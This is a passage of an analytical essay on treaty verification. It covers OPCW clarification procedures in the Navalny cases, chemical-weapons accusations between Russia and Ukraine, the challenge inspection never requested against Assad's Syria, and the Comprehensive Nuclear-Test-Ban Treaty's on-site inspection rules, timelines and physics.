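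Unlike the Salisbury attack, which took place in the accusing country, Navalny's poisoning took place in the accused one, where any laboratory involved would also have been. The only evidence Germany could invite outside experts to examine was the patient himself. A challenge inspection could in principle have covered both the places where he had stayed and a suspected laboratory, but no government requested one. On 7 October, France and Germany announced that they would propose European sanctions because they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian responsibility and Russia had offered no credible alternative, according to Meduza's *France and Germany to propose EU sanctions against Russia over Navalny's poisoning* (2020).

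Russia was the first to use the treaty's clarification procedure in the Navalny case. On 23 September 2020 it sent Germany a formal request under Article IX for everything Germany had on the case, including test results and biological samples, and demanded an answer within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Russia also asked the Secretariat for a technical assistance visit, but then did not accept the standard procedures that the Secretariat offered. The accused state was therefore inviting inspectors itself and could hold up their visit by disagreeing about the terms.

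### Ten days to answer

On 5 October 2021, more than a year after the poisoning, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia under the same provision of the treaty, which gave Russia ten days to answer. They asked for a detailed account of what Russia had done to investigate the use of a chemical weapon on its territory and why it had delayed the OPCW's visit, according to The Moscow Times' *West Pushes Russia for Answers on Navalny Poisoning* (2021).

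Russia took two days to reply. On 7 October, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry (2021), it gave the Secretariat a note with two annexes. One responded to the 45 countries. The other put Russia's own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which Russia complained it had been asking "to no avail". Russia's ambassador to the OPCW called the response exhaustive. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reports that the four governments then replied, and that Sweden referred questions about the formula of the chemicals to Germany because Sweden had tested the samples at Germany's request. It adds that Russia was still refusing to open an investigation. In March 2026 the European Union (2026) said that the world was still waiting for a credible response.

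The rule requires an answer "sufficient" to resolve the doubt. It is easy to check whether an answer arrived on time, but the treaty does not appoint anyone to rule promptly on whether it was sufficient, and the two sides will naturally disagree.

In June 2025, Mauritania, Chad and Benin each asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Sudan. Mauritania's request is dated 4 June, and the document forwarding all three to Sudan is dated 17 June, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). The council is supposed to forward such requests within 24 hours of receiving them, so it missed that limit by a wide margin unless Mauritania's letter took nearly two weeks to arrive. Council members had Sudan's clarifications by 23 June. The council noted them and kept the matter open. It was still open eight months later, when Britain, worried by reports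 of chemical attacks in Sudan, urged the Sudanese government to publish the findings of its own investigation.

The most recent case concerns Navalny again. He was imprisoned after returning to Russia and died in custody in February 2024. Russia attributed the death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin of South American frogs, in samples from his body. They pointed out that it does not occur naturally in Russia (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). The public evidence was in one respect thinner than in 2018 or 2020, because the announcement rested on the five governments' own analysis, without a confirming test by the OPCW. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington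 think tank, urged the five governments to invite a technical assistance visit to fill that gap, and the United States and its partners to push for an OPCW investigation inside Russia.

Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the accusation as absurd and argued that toxins belong solely under the treaty on biological weapons. That treaty has no inspectorate, and complaints under it go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that any toxic chemical can formally fall under the chemical treaty. He seems to be right, since that treaty bans poisons based on their intended use.

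On 5 March the five governments asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia, and the chairperson forwarded the request the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). France (2026) reminded the council during the session that one of the questions was how the toxin had got into Navalny's body. Russia replied on 13 March, two days before its deadline. France wrote to the council again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, which is when the five could ordinarily seek a special session of all the members.

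Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, told the council that the second poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme, in addition to Novichok, and that "this is why we request answers from Russia". The accusation is a textbook ground for a challenge inspection, but Germany cited it as the reason for a questionnaire.

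Blum thought an inspection would probably have achieved little. He believed someone had most likely made the epibatidine in an ordinary chemical laboratory and could easily have removed the traces before inspectors arrived. The treaty's timetable supports this view, since an undeclared site can have five days between notice and entry, which is enough time to clean a laboratory bench. His argument is weaker if there was a standing programme, as Germany alleged. Evidence of staff, suppliers and years of records would be harder to remove in five days than a few flasks, although the host would be allowed to withhold sensitive papers from inspectors.

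### Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons in their war. Korczynski told the council in March 2026 that Russia routinely used riot control agents such as tear gas, as well as chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Police may use tear gas, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. In July 2026, Moskva 24's *РФ представила ОЗХО сведения о нарушениях Киевом обязательств по конвенции о химоружии* (2026) relayed Russia's claim that smoke grenades containing chloropicrin had been found in Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region.

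The public evidence for Ukraine's accusation is stronger than for Russia's. Ukraine has received three technical assistance visits, which confirmed riot control agents in the samples it provided, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and was quoting the Ukrainian delegation, but the visits are on record at the OPCW. Russia has relied on its own tests, citing analyses from a Defence Ministry laboratory in March 2025, according to TASS's *Russia bewildered at OPCW's lack of response to evidence*. The laboratory's OPCW certification is evidence of its competence, but it doesn't show who chose the samples.

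The Ukrainian results are also limited, because they establish that a sample contained tear gas but not who fired it. The Ukrainian ambassador, Andriy Kostin, therefore asked for OPCW mechanisms that can also identify the perpetrators and the people who gave the orders. The UK government responded in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* by supporting a Secretariat plan to lend technical expertise to attribution efforts led by Ukraine.

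A challenge inspection would be of little use at the front, where the chemical disperses and the trench may change hands. It would be more useful at the depots and factories that supply the grenades, but these are deep inside Russia, where Ukraine cannot invite inspectors.

Besides accusing Ukrainian troops of using chemicals, Russia claims to have found a whole system for producing toxic substances on Ukrainian territory. Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of a Russian state news agency, attributes this claim to Tarabrin. Ukraine is a member of the convention, so Russia could name an alleged production site there and demand an inspection. Instead, it asked the Secretariat in July 2025 to send experts to Russia for technical assistance. According to TASS, the Russian side hoped a visit would dispel any doubts about its statements. But a team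 in Russia could examine only what Russia has collected, not the alleged plants in Ukraine.

Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 notes on Ukraine in three years, according to a foreign ministry official cited in Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). OPCW experts had still not visited Russia by November 2026. Tarabrin, Russia's permanent representative to the OPCW, blamed forces inside the organisation that did not want to damage Ukraine's image as the innocent party, and said he hoped for a visit in 2027. He also acknowledged, in Popov's *Тарабрин заявил, что Россия ожидает визит специалистов ОЗХО в 2027 году* (2026), that the two sides still had to agree on organisational and practical questions, including how to respect the Secretariat's internal procedures. Disagreement over procedures had also held up the visit that Russia requested after Navalny's first poisoning.

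Russia has faced minor political consequences in The Hague. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, and on 24 November 2026 UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) reported that Russia had failed to win one for the fourth time in a row, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia. Russia still has the right to request a challenge inspection.

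By then Russia's invitation was sixteen months old. The treaty sets no deadlines for a technical assistance visit, so either side can prolong the talks about terms. A challenge inspection of a named plant in Ukraine would have had deadlines of hours and days, although the war would have made it harder to get a team into the country in time.

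## Syria: hidden chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

Syria provides better evidence of what a challenge inspection would have found than the disputes over Russia and Ukraine, where outsiders can only guess. President Bashar al-Assad, whose government hid chemical weapons for more than a decade, lost power in December 2024, and his successors let inspectors search. The inspectors found bombs, rockets and ingredients for nerve agent that Syria had never declared. Any other member of the convention could have demanded a challenge inspection while Assad ruled, but none did.

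### What Syria declared

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. US President Barack Obama threatened a limited military strike, and Russia, Syria's ally, urged it to join the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid one. Syria acceded on 14 September and declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons six days later, according to Greengarden's 2019 article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written as a law student.

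The UN Security Council backed the deal with Resolution 2118. The deal, as Greengarden quotes it, required Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to "any and all sites" in the country. On paper, this was a stronger right than a challenge inspection, which lets the host keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after they land.

The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). One inspector said afterwards that everything the inspectors knew about was gone, but that they knew only what Syria had told them.

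### What the OPCW sent instead

From 2014 a declaration assessment team tried to find out whether Syria's list was complete. It questioned the government and largely depended on it for documents and visits. Syria added four secret facilities to its list by October 2014, according to a Guardian report that Greengarden cites. But of the 26 problems that the OPCW has reported since 2014, it had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The team could identify inconsistencies in Syria's account, but could not tell from them which building to search.

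Meanwhile, the attacks continued. Greengarden cites a count of at least 336 during the war, about 98 percent of them attributed to the government. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

In 2014 the OPCW also set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reported attacks. Its members could visit the scene, take samples and interview witnesses, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. They went to places where people had been exposed, which are rarely where the weapons are made or stored.

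Inspectors reached Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, roughly two weeks after a chemical attack there. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on an apartment building, killing about 43 people by Greengarden's account. The OPCW dispatched the mission on 12 April. Two days later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Explosives, the general danger and a hostile crowd then kept the team out of Douma until almost a week after it reached Syria. Its report, published in March 2019, concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine.

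A joint UN and OPCW body had been responsible for identifying the attackers, but its mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension. The convention's members replaced it in June 2018 with the Investigation and Identification Team. The team tries to identify who was responsible in cases where the OPCW has found that chemical weapons had likely been used and the joint body had not issued a report.

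Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. Assad's government did not cooperate with the team, according to Abdulghany's commentary *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

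In response to this report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday. The council had also ordered new inspections in July 2020, but in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for conditions safe enough to carry them out.

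### The inspections at Barzah

The closest thing to a challenge inspection took place at Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus. It belonged to an agency that the US Treasury held responsible for developing Syria's non-conventional weapons. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with unfettered access to every building and room.

The OPCW notified Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, the government postponed the visit, citing security. The inspectors gained access on 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice, but did not inspect every area. When they returned in November, their samples contained no chemicals on the treaty's lists, and they saw nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations.

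Five months later, 76 of the coalition's missiles hit Barzah. Scientists who worked there insisted it made medicines. It may have been free of chemical weapons all along, or Syria may have used the five weeks to remove them. Greengarden suspects it held chlorine, which is not on the lists. The published inspection results can't settle this because they don't include which chemicals the laboratories looked for.

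### What inspectors found after Assad

A few days after Assad fell, the OPCW's Director-General told an emergency meeting of the council that Syria had still not declared its full programme (OPCW, 2024). Israel meanwhile bombed what it called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them from radicals. The strikes may also have destroyed evidence. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, cited the strikes as one reason he did not expect a completely accurate declaration.

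OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. Over the next fourteen months, its teams visited more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and a second set of samples contained another. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

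The main discovery came in May 2026, when OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. Katoub put the number of munitions at more than 70. According to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026), he said the searches, at three locations, had also turned up raw ingredients for sarin, as well as hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces used in making the nerve agent.

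Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Russia's delegate told the OPCW's supporters to "cool their ardour" until someone had examined the finds properly, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. But by then Syria itself was saying that the weapons were Assad's. On 15 June it amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions and two sites where it was storing the finds.

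On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. In a statement quoted in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026), the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. Syria had not met the conditions set in 2020, and the same 19 problems were still open, but the previous November the members had allowed the council to make an exception based on progress.

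In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Nakamitsu told the Security Council on 3 September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, confirmed the figure to the members' annual conference on 24 November. She added that earlier that month a team had identified what seemed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). The search may now run short of money because the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz warned in October in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

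The finds prove that Assad's declaration was false. A British diplomat told the Security Council that they also disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. Empty bombs alone cannot prove there was an active programme after 2014, because they could be left over from before 2013. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence. But keeping the bombs undeclared was a violation whatever their age, and challenge inspections are meant to find weapons hidden at undeclared sites.

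### The legal case for a challenge

Paul Walker, an arms control specialist at the environmental organisation Green Cross International, asked why the United States had not requested an inspection of these facilities if it knew enough about them to fire missiles at them in the April 2018 air strikes.

Greengarden argues that another member state should have requested a challenge inspection. The fact-finding mission could establish only that an attack had happened, while a challenge inspection could go to the places where Syria made and stored its weapons. Syria was never going to request an investigation of itself, but Article IX allowed any other member to request a challenge inspection. The request would have had to give the site's precise boundaries, which the three governments clearly had.

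Syria would probably have objected that its accusers had to exhaust all consultations first, as China, Iran and Russia have argued in the past. Greengarden prefers the European Union's reading, and the text supports him. The passage on consultation begins "without prejudice to" the right to a challenge inspection. The negotiators also weakened the wording on consultation, changing "shall make every effort" in an earlier draft to "should, whenever possible".

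Greengarden is also right about the vote. Stopping an inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, so eleven members could have let this one proceed by not voting to stop it. He names twelve members, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the air strikes.

On paper, a request on the morning of 8 April 2018, the day after the Douma attack, could also have put inspectors inside Barzah by about 14 April, when the missiles hit it. In Tucker's imaginary case, the first inspectors landed 33 hours after the request. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let them in, which makes the total just under six days.

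Greengarden is less convincing about retaliation. He expects the council would have dismissed a Syrian demand to inspect an American site as frivolous and blocked it, but the 31-vote rule would have protected that demand too, because Syria's supporters would have needed only eleven members to withhold their votes. A better answer is that the United States could have tolerated such an inspection, since managed access exists to protect a host's secrets.

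### Where the inspectors would have gone

Barzah, the site Greengarden concentrates on, was probably a poor choice for a challenge inspection. Inspectors had been there twice in the previous fourteen months. If it held chlorine, a challenge team might have struggled to prove a violation, because chlorine has many lawful industrial uses and the treaty bans it only when it is intended as a weapon. The host could also have limited sample analysis to chemicals on the treaty's lists. The other two targets, in a bunker complex near Homs, might have been more promising, since the complex was reportedly the main location of Syria's sarin production equipment.

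Days after the strikes, American officials said that much of the stockpile was scattered far beyond the three targets, some of it reportedly in schools and apartment buildings. Greengarden takes this as a sign that it was not too late to request an inspection, but the dispersal would also have made it hard to choose a site. He argues that the accusers could have relied on the thousands of videos that victims had posted online and kept their intelligence secret. The videos are good evidence that attacks took place and might well have met the treaty's low standard for a request, but they do not show where the air force kept its bombs.

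The searches since 2025 give a rough idea of the odds. By May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might be places Syria should have declared, or about one in five. If each challenge had the same chance of success, five in a row would all fail about a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

This is only an illustration, and it may overstate how well a challenge inspection would have worked under Assad. The OPCW chose its sites with help from the new government and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. Assad would also have had time to move material. American, British or French intelligence might have improved the chances of success, but none of the three governments ever tested it by naming a site for a challenge inspection.

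The rules on recording traffic would have taken effect too late to stop Assad from moving weapons undetected, though Greengarden hopes otherwise. Syrian soldiers would have had at least a day to load a lorry before anyone had to record its number plate. The bombs found in 2026 may also have been somewhere else in 2018.

Some of the evidence was durable, however. Buried barrels still contained traces of chemical agent after years in the ground, and the new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. Knowing the right location therefore mattered more than arriving a few days sooner, because a team at the right site would have had a fair chance of finding something even if it arrived weeks late.

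### Whether they could have entered safely

Inspectors in Syria faced danger, as the fact-finding mission did in Douma, and the risk continued after Assad's rule ended. The OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026 after Iran's war with the US and Israel made the region more dangerous, and it did not send another team to suspected sites until early May. In September Syria's ambassador complained to the Security Council that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

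The danger to inspectors varied by site. Douma had been a battlefield days before they arrived, while Barzah was close to the capital and the OPCW had already worked there twice without reported harm. An inspection at Barzah in April 2018 would probably have been feasible if the coalition had held its fire.

A harder problem was that the government under suspicion also controlled the inspectors' security. It could call any road unsafe, and the OPCW could not reasonably send inspectors to check. Syria cited security to delay the first Barzah visit by four weeks. A challenge inspection's deadlines would have made a similar delay easier to recognise as obstruction, but they would not have forced Syria to let inspectors in. Greengarden himself thought Assad would probably refuse entry.

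### Whether a clean result would have helped Assad

Laura Holgate, who worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama administration, warned that if inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW. She was talking about investigations of attacks, but the same worry applies to challenge inspections. Greengarden replies that a clean result at one site does not exonerate a country, and that the treaty sets no limit on further requests.

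He is right about the law, but his own article shows how useful a clean inspection result can be to the accused. He cites the November 2017 inspection of Barzah to question why the coalition bombed it. The result gave critics of the strikes a good argument, but it did not dissuade the three coalition governments, which already believed Assad was guilty.

A challenge inspection would have been riskier for the accusers because they would have picked the site themselves. If they had chosen the wrong one, Assad could have said that the best American intelligence had led to an empty building, even if his bombs were in another province. A second request would then have been harder to justify, although the legal right to make it would have been the same. The risk was worth taking only if someone had a specific and recent lead.

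A Syrian refusal might have served the accusers better than an inspection that found nothing. It would have been an open breach of the treaty, which is much easier to explain to the public than 19 unresolved problems in a declaration. But the breach probably would not have forced Assad to open the site. He ignored the council's 90-day ultimatum in 2020, and as a penalty, nine months later, Syria lost its vote and its eligibility for office in The Hague.

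## The nuclear test ban's on-site inspection

In Syria, foreign governments rarely knew which building to search. Distant seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion of ordinary size and roughly locate it within hours, but some of the best evidence starts to disappear immediately. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore lets inspectors start quickly, search a very large area and work for up to 130 days.

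The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its official text is available from the CTBTO (2023), the Vienna organisation preparing the treaty's verification system. Article IV sets out the right to an on-site inspection and the votes that control it, and a Protocol limits the area, the methods and the size of the team. The sole purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, where possible, to gather facts that might identify who was responsible. No government can request one yet because the treaty is not in force.

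### What a request must contain

Most requests would probably begin with data from the International Monitoring System. The treaty text on the CTBTO website provides for 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactivity, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. A government may also rely on national technical means, provided it obtained the information in line with general principles of international law. It may not rely on an informant, such as the plant worker whose story helped start Tucker's imaginary chemical case.

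The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires an inspection request to give the estimated time, position and depth of the event, with margins of error, and "all data upon which the request is based". Unlike in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state must show what its sensors recorded.

The requesting state must also draw the proposed inspection area on a map. The area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres (a little larger than Berlin), and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 kilometres, so the state needs to know the location of the explosion to within roughly that distance.

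Finally, the request must report the result of any earlier consultation or explain why there was none. A government with doubts can ask the other state directly, and that state then has 48 hours to answer, compared with ten days under the chemical treaty. Sending the question through the Executive Council can add a day each way. Open Nuclear Network (2024), a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, considers this clarification procedure much less developed than the monitoring stations and the inspections.

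### Four days to decide

The accusing state sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General has two hours to acknowledge it, six hours to pass it to the accused state and 24 hours to send it to every other member. He must also immediately ask the accused state for an explanation, which it has 72 hours to provide. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the Director-General asks for the explanation at hour 6, the reply can arrive as late as hour 78, which leaves the council 18 hours to study it.

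The accused state therefore sees the map within six hours, much earlier than an accuser must reveal the site under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test ban also requires formal notice at least 24 hours before the inspectors arrive, but the host learns little new from it. If the inspectors arrive at the deadline, six days after the request, the host will have known the area for 138 hours.

A state cannot move a cavity several hundred metres underground, so allowing five or six days before inspectors arrive is more defensible than it looks. In that time, however, the state could still remove cables and instruments, resurface disturbed ground and seal a tunnel.

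### Thirty votes to start

At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for the inspection. An earlier draft of the treaty required a simple majority of 26, but negotiators raised this to 30 in August 1996, mainly to satisfy China. Under this green-light rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, while under the chemical treaty's red-light rule, it helps the inspection go ahead.

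| | Chemical treaty | Test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that decide the matter | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Abstentions and absences it can survive if nobody votes against the inspection | All 41 | 21 |
| The same, if accuser and accused both sit on the council | All 39 | 19 |
| Council fails to decide in time | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |

The third row is lower because the accusing and accused states may take part in the debate but not vote. Votes against the inspection count toward the same limit as abstentions and absences, so if ten members of a full test-ban council oppose it, only eleven others can abstain or stay away without blocking it.

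An on-site inspection under the test ban treaty needs 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council, so it would fail by five votes if 25 members voted in favour, 10 voted against and 16 abstained. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. If that council divided in about the same proportions, with 20 in favour, 8 against and 13 abstaining, the inspection would go ahead because its opponents would be 23 votes short.

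The seats are distributed by region, with ten for North America and Western Europe. If the United States accused China and both were on the council, the other Western members could supply nine votes. Washington would need 21 more from the remaining 40 members, many of which trade heavily with China and would gain nothing from taking sides. If enough of them abstained, the request would fail.

The green-light rule prevents a single rival from imposing an inspection that can occupy forty people for months across an area the size of a city. It should also discourage refusal, since a host that refuses an approved inspection defies at least thirty governments. But the high threshold seems more than the treaty needed to deter harassment, because the council can also penalize abuse. If it rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend the accuser's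 right to request inspections or bar it from the council for a time.

### From the vote to the ground

The team must reach the point of entry within six days after the council receives the request. If the council takes the full 96 hours it has to decide, only two days remain for travel, so the Secretariat begins its preparations before the vote and stops them if the council rejects the request. Each member must choose its points of entry so that a team can reach any possible inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours.

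After landing, the inspectors present their mandate and an initial plan, and the host briefs them on terrain, safety and confidentiality. The host may check that their equipment is on the approved list, but the checks do not extend any deadline. The host must bring the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival unless the two sides agree on another time. Even then, the inspectors must start work within 72 hours of arrival. The treaty therefore allows at most nine days between the request and the start of work, with four for the decision, two for the journey and three after arrival.

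The team may have at most 40 members in the country at once, not counting extra people for drilling, and none may come from the state that requested the inspection or the inspected state. The inspection area can be as large as 1,000 square kilometres, or 25 for each member of a full team. Inspectors first narrow the search with one helicopter or aeroplane survey, lasting up to 12 hours in total and flown no higher than 1,500 metres, to look for craters, new roads and disturbed soil.

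The state requesting an inspection may also propose an observer, whom the host may refuse, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host has 12 hours after the council approves the inspection to decide on the observer, according to the treaty text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

### Tremors and gases

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and leaves a cavity, surrounded by cracked rock that goes on settling and sometimes collapses. This causes small tremors that are too weak for distant stations to detect, but inspectors can use seismometers placed a few kilometres away to record them and locate the cavity. Aftershocks generally become less frequent in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, a pattern that the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori described in 1894, so tremors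 are about a ninth as frequent on day 9 as on day 1, and about a twenty-ninth as frequent on day 29. A large test can produce tremors for years, but after a small one the inspectors may have only a few weeks to detect them.

Two radioactive gases provide more direct evidence. Xenon-133 forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and half of it decays every 5.2 days. Argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock, and half of it decays every 35 days. Both are chemically inert, so they can seep through cracks without sticking to the rock. The fraction left after *t* days is

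2^(−t / half-life)

The table applies this to the latest time allowed for each step, for a request made on the day of the explosion and for one made 30 days later.

| Step | Days after request | Xenon-133, same-day request | Argon-37, same-day request | Xenon-133, 30-day wait | Argon-37, 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lands | 6 | 45% | 89% | 0.8% | 49% |
| Work begins | 9 | 30% | 84% | 0.6% | 46% |
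| Progress report due | 29 | 2% | 56% | 0.04% | 31% |
| First 60 days end | 64 | 0.02% | 28% | 0.0004% | 16% |
| Longest extension ends | 134 | 0.000002% | 7% | Practically none | 4% |

The wait before a request, which has no deadline, could easily cost more than everything after it. A month of hesitation destroys 98 percent of the xenon and 45 percent of the argon before the procedure has even begun. (Computer logs have no half-life and last until someone deletes them.)

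Even a small percentage of the radioactive gas from an underground nuclear explosion can be enough to detect if it escapes. A one-kiloton explosion, about a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, produces roughly 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133, meaning 10¹⁶ atoms decay every second. Instruments can detect a few thousandths of a becquerel in a cubic metre of air. It is harder to know whether and when the gas will reach the surface.

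In *Trace Gas Emissions on Geological Faults as Indicators of Underground Nuclear Testing*, Carrigan and colleagues (1996) reported a rare experiment on how long gas from an underground explosion takes to reach the surface. They released two tracer gases in a one-kiloton chemical explosion about 400 metres under the Nevada desert and sampled the soil above. Falling air pressure during storms drew the gases up along natural faults. The first took 50 days to appear and the second more than a year. From these results they predicted that, after a nuclear explosion of the same size, xenon-133 would become detectable in about 50 days and argon-37 in about 80.

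About 0.1 percent of the xenon would remain by day 50, and 21 percent of the argon by day 80. If the inspection is requested on the day of the explosion, day 50 falls within its first 60 days and day 80 falls in the extension. An inspector who arrives on day 6 may therefore be in time for the aftershocks but weeks too early for the gas, unless some of it escaped at the start. Geology and weather vary widely, so one experiment at one site is weak evidence for a general timetable, but it shows why a team might need to arrive quickly and then wait weeks for the gas.

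Argon-37 is also better evidence of a nuclear explosion than xenon-133 because it has few other sources, apart from a little that cosmic rays create in the soil. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon-133 into the air all the time.

### Sixty days, and seventy more

The first inspection period lasts up to 60 days from the council's approval. On the slowest timetable, five of those days pass before the team starts work. An extension can add up to 70 days, for a maximum of 130. The council votes at several points in the process, and the default outcome differs from one vote to the next.

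| Decision | Time for the vote | Votes needed | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 96 hours from the request | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after the progress report | 72 hours | 26 to stop | It continues |
| Drill | 72 hours | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend by up to 70 days | 72 hours | 26 to approve | It ends by day 60 |
| End early on the team's advice | 72 hours | 34 to refuse | It ends |

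The inspection team must submit a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. Although an inspection needs the council's approval to begin, it then continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it. Until the council has considered the report and let the inspection continue, the team may only photograph the ground, measure radiation, take samples and listen for aftershocks. After that, it may also ask for access to buildings and look for a cavity using ground-penetrating radar, magnetic and gravity surveys, and artificial seismic waves.

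This order fits the physics fairly well. Inspectors listen for aftershocks first because they fade, whereas a cavity will still be there on day 30. The rule that keeps inspectors out of buildings is harder to justify on those grounds, because a host can empty a control room in less than 25 days.

Drilling can settle whether an underground explosion was nuclear. A nuclear explosion melts rock, which hardens into glass at the bottom of the cavity and traps fission products that last for decades. A drill can bring up a sample of this glass, but this requires a heavy rig and a good estimate of where the glass is. The sample could also reveal something about the weapon's design, which may help explain why drilling requires a separate vote. Even if drilling is approved, the host may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain radioactive or other products relevant to the inspection.

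### What the host may close off

The host may declare restricted-access sites within the inspection area. Each site can cover up to 4 square kilometres, and together they can cover no more than 50, which is 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area. The inspectors can place instruments up to a site's boundary and look at any open ground inside. If they show credibly that they need to enter, the host must admit some of them for specific tasks, but it negotiates the terms and makes the final decision on access.

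A square site of four square kilometres easily covers the surface above a test, but no point in it is more than a kilometre from the edge, so a seismometer outside can pick up fairly small tremors. Gas that rises in the middle is easier to hide than tremors because it may thin out before it reaches a sampler at the fence.

The host state may examine every photograph and keep those that show unrelated secrets. The inspection team must analyse its samples on site where possible, and may send them to an outside laboratory only if it shows the need to do so. At the end, the host state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report.

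### Nine missing ratifications

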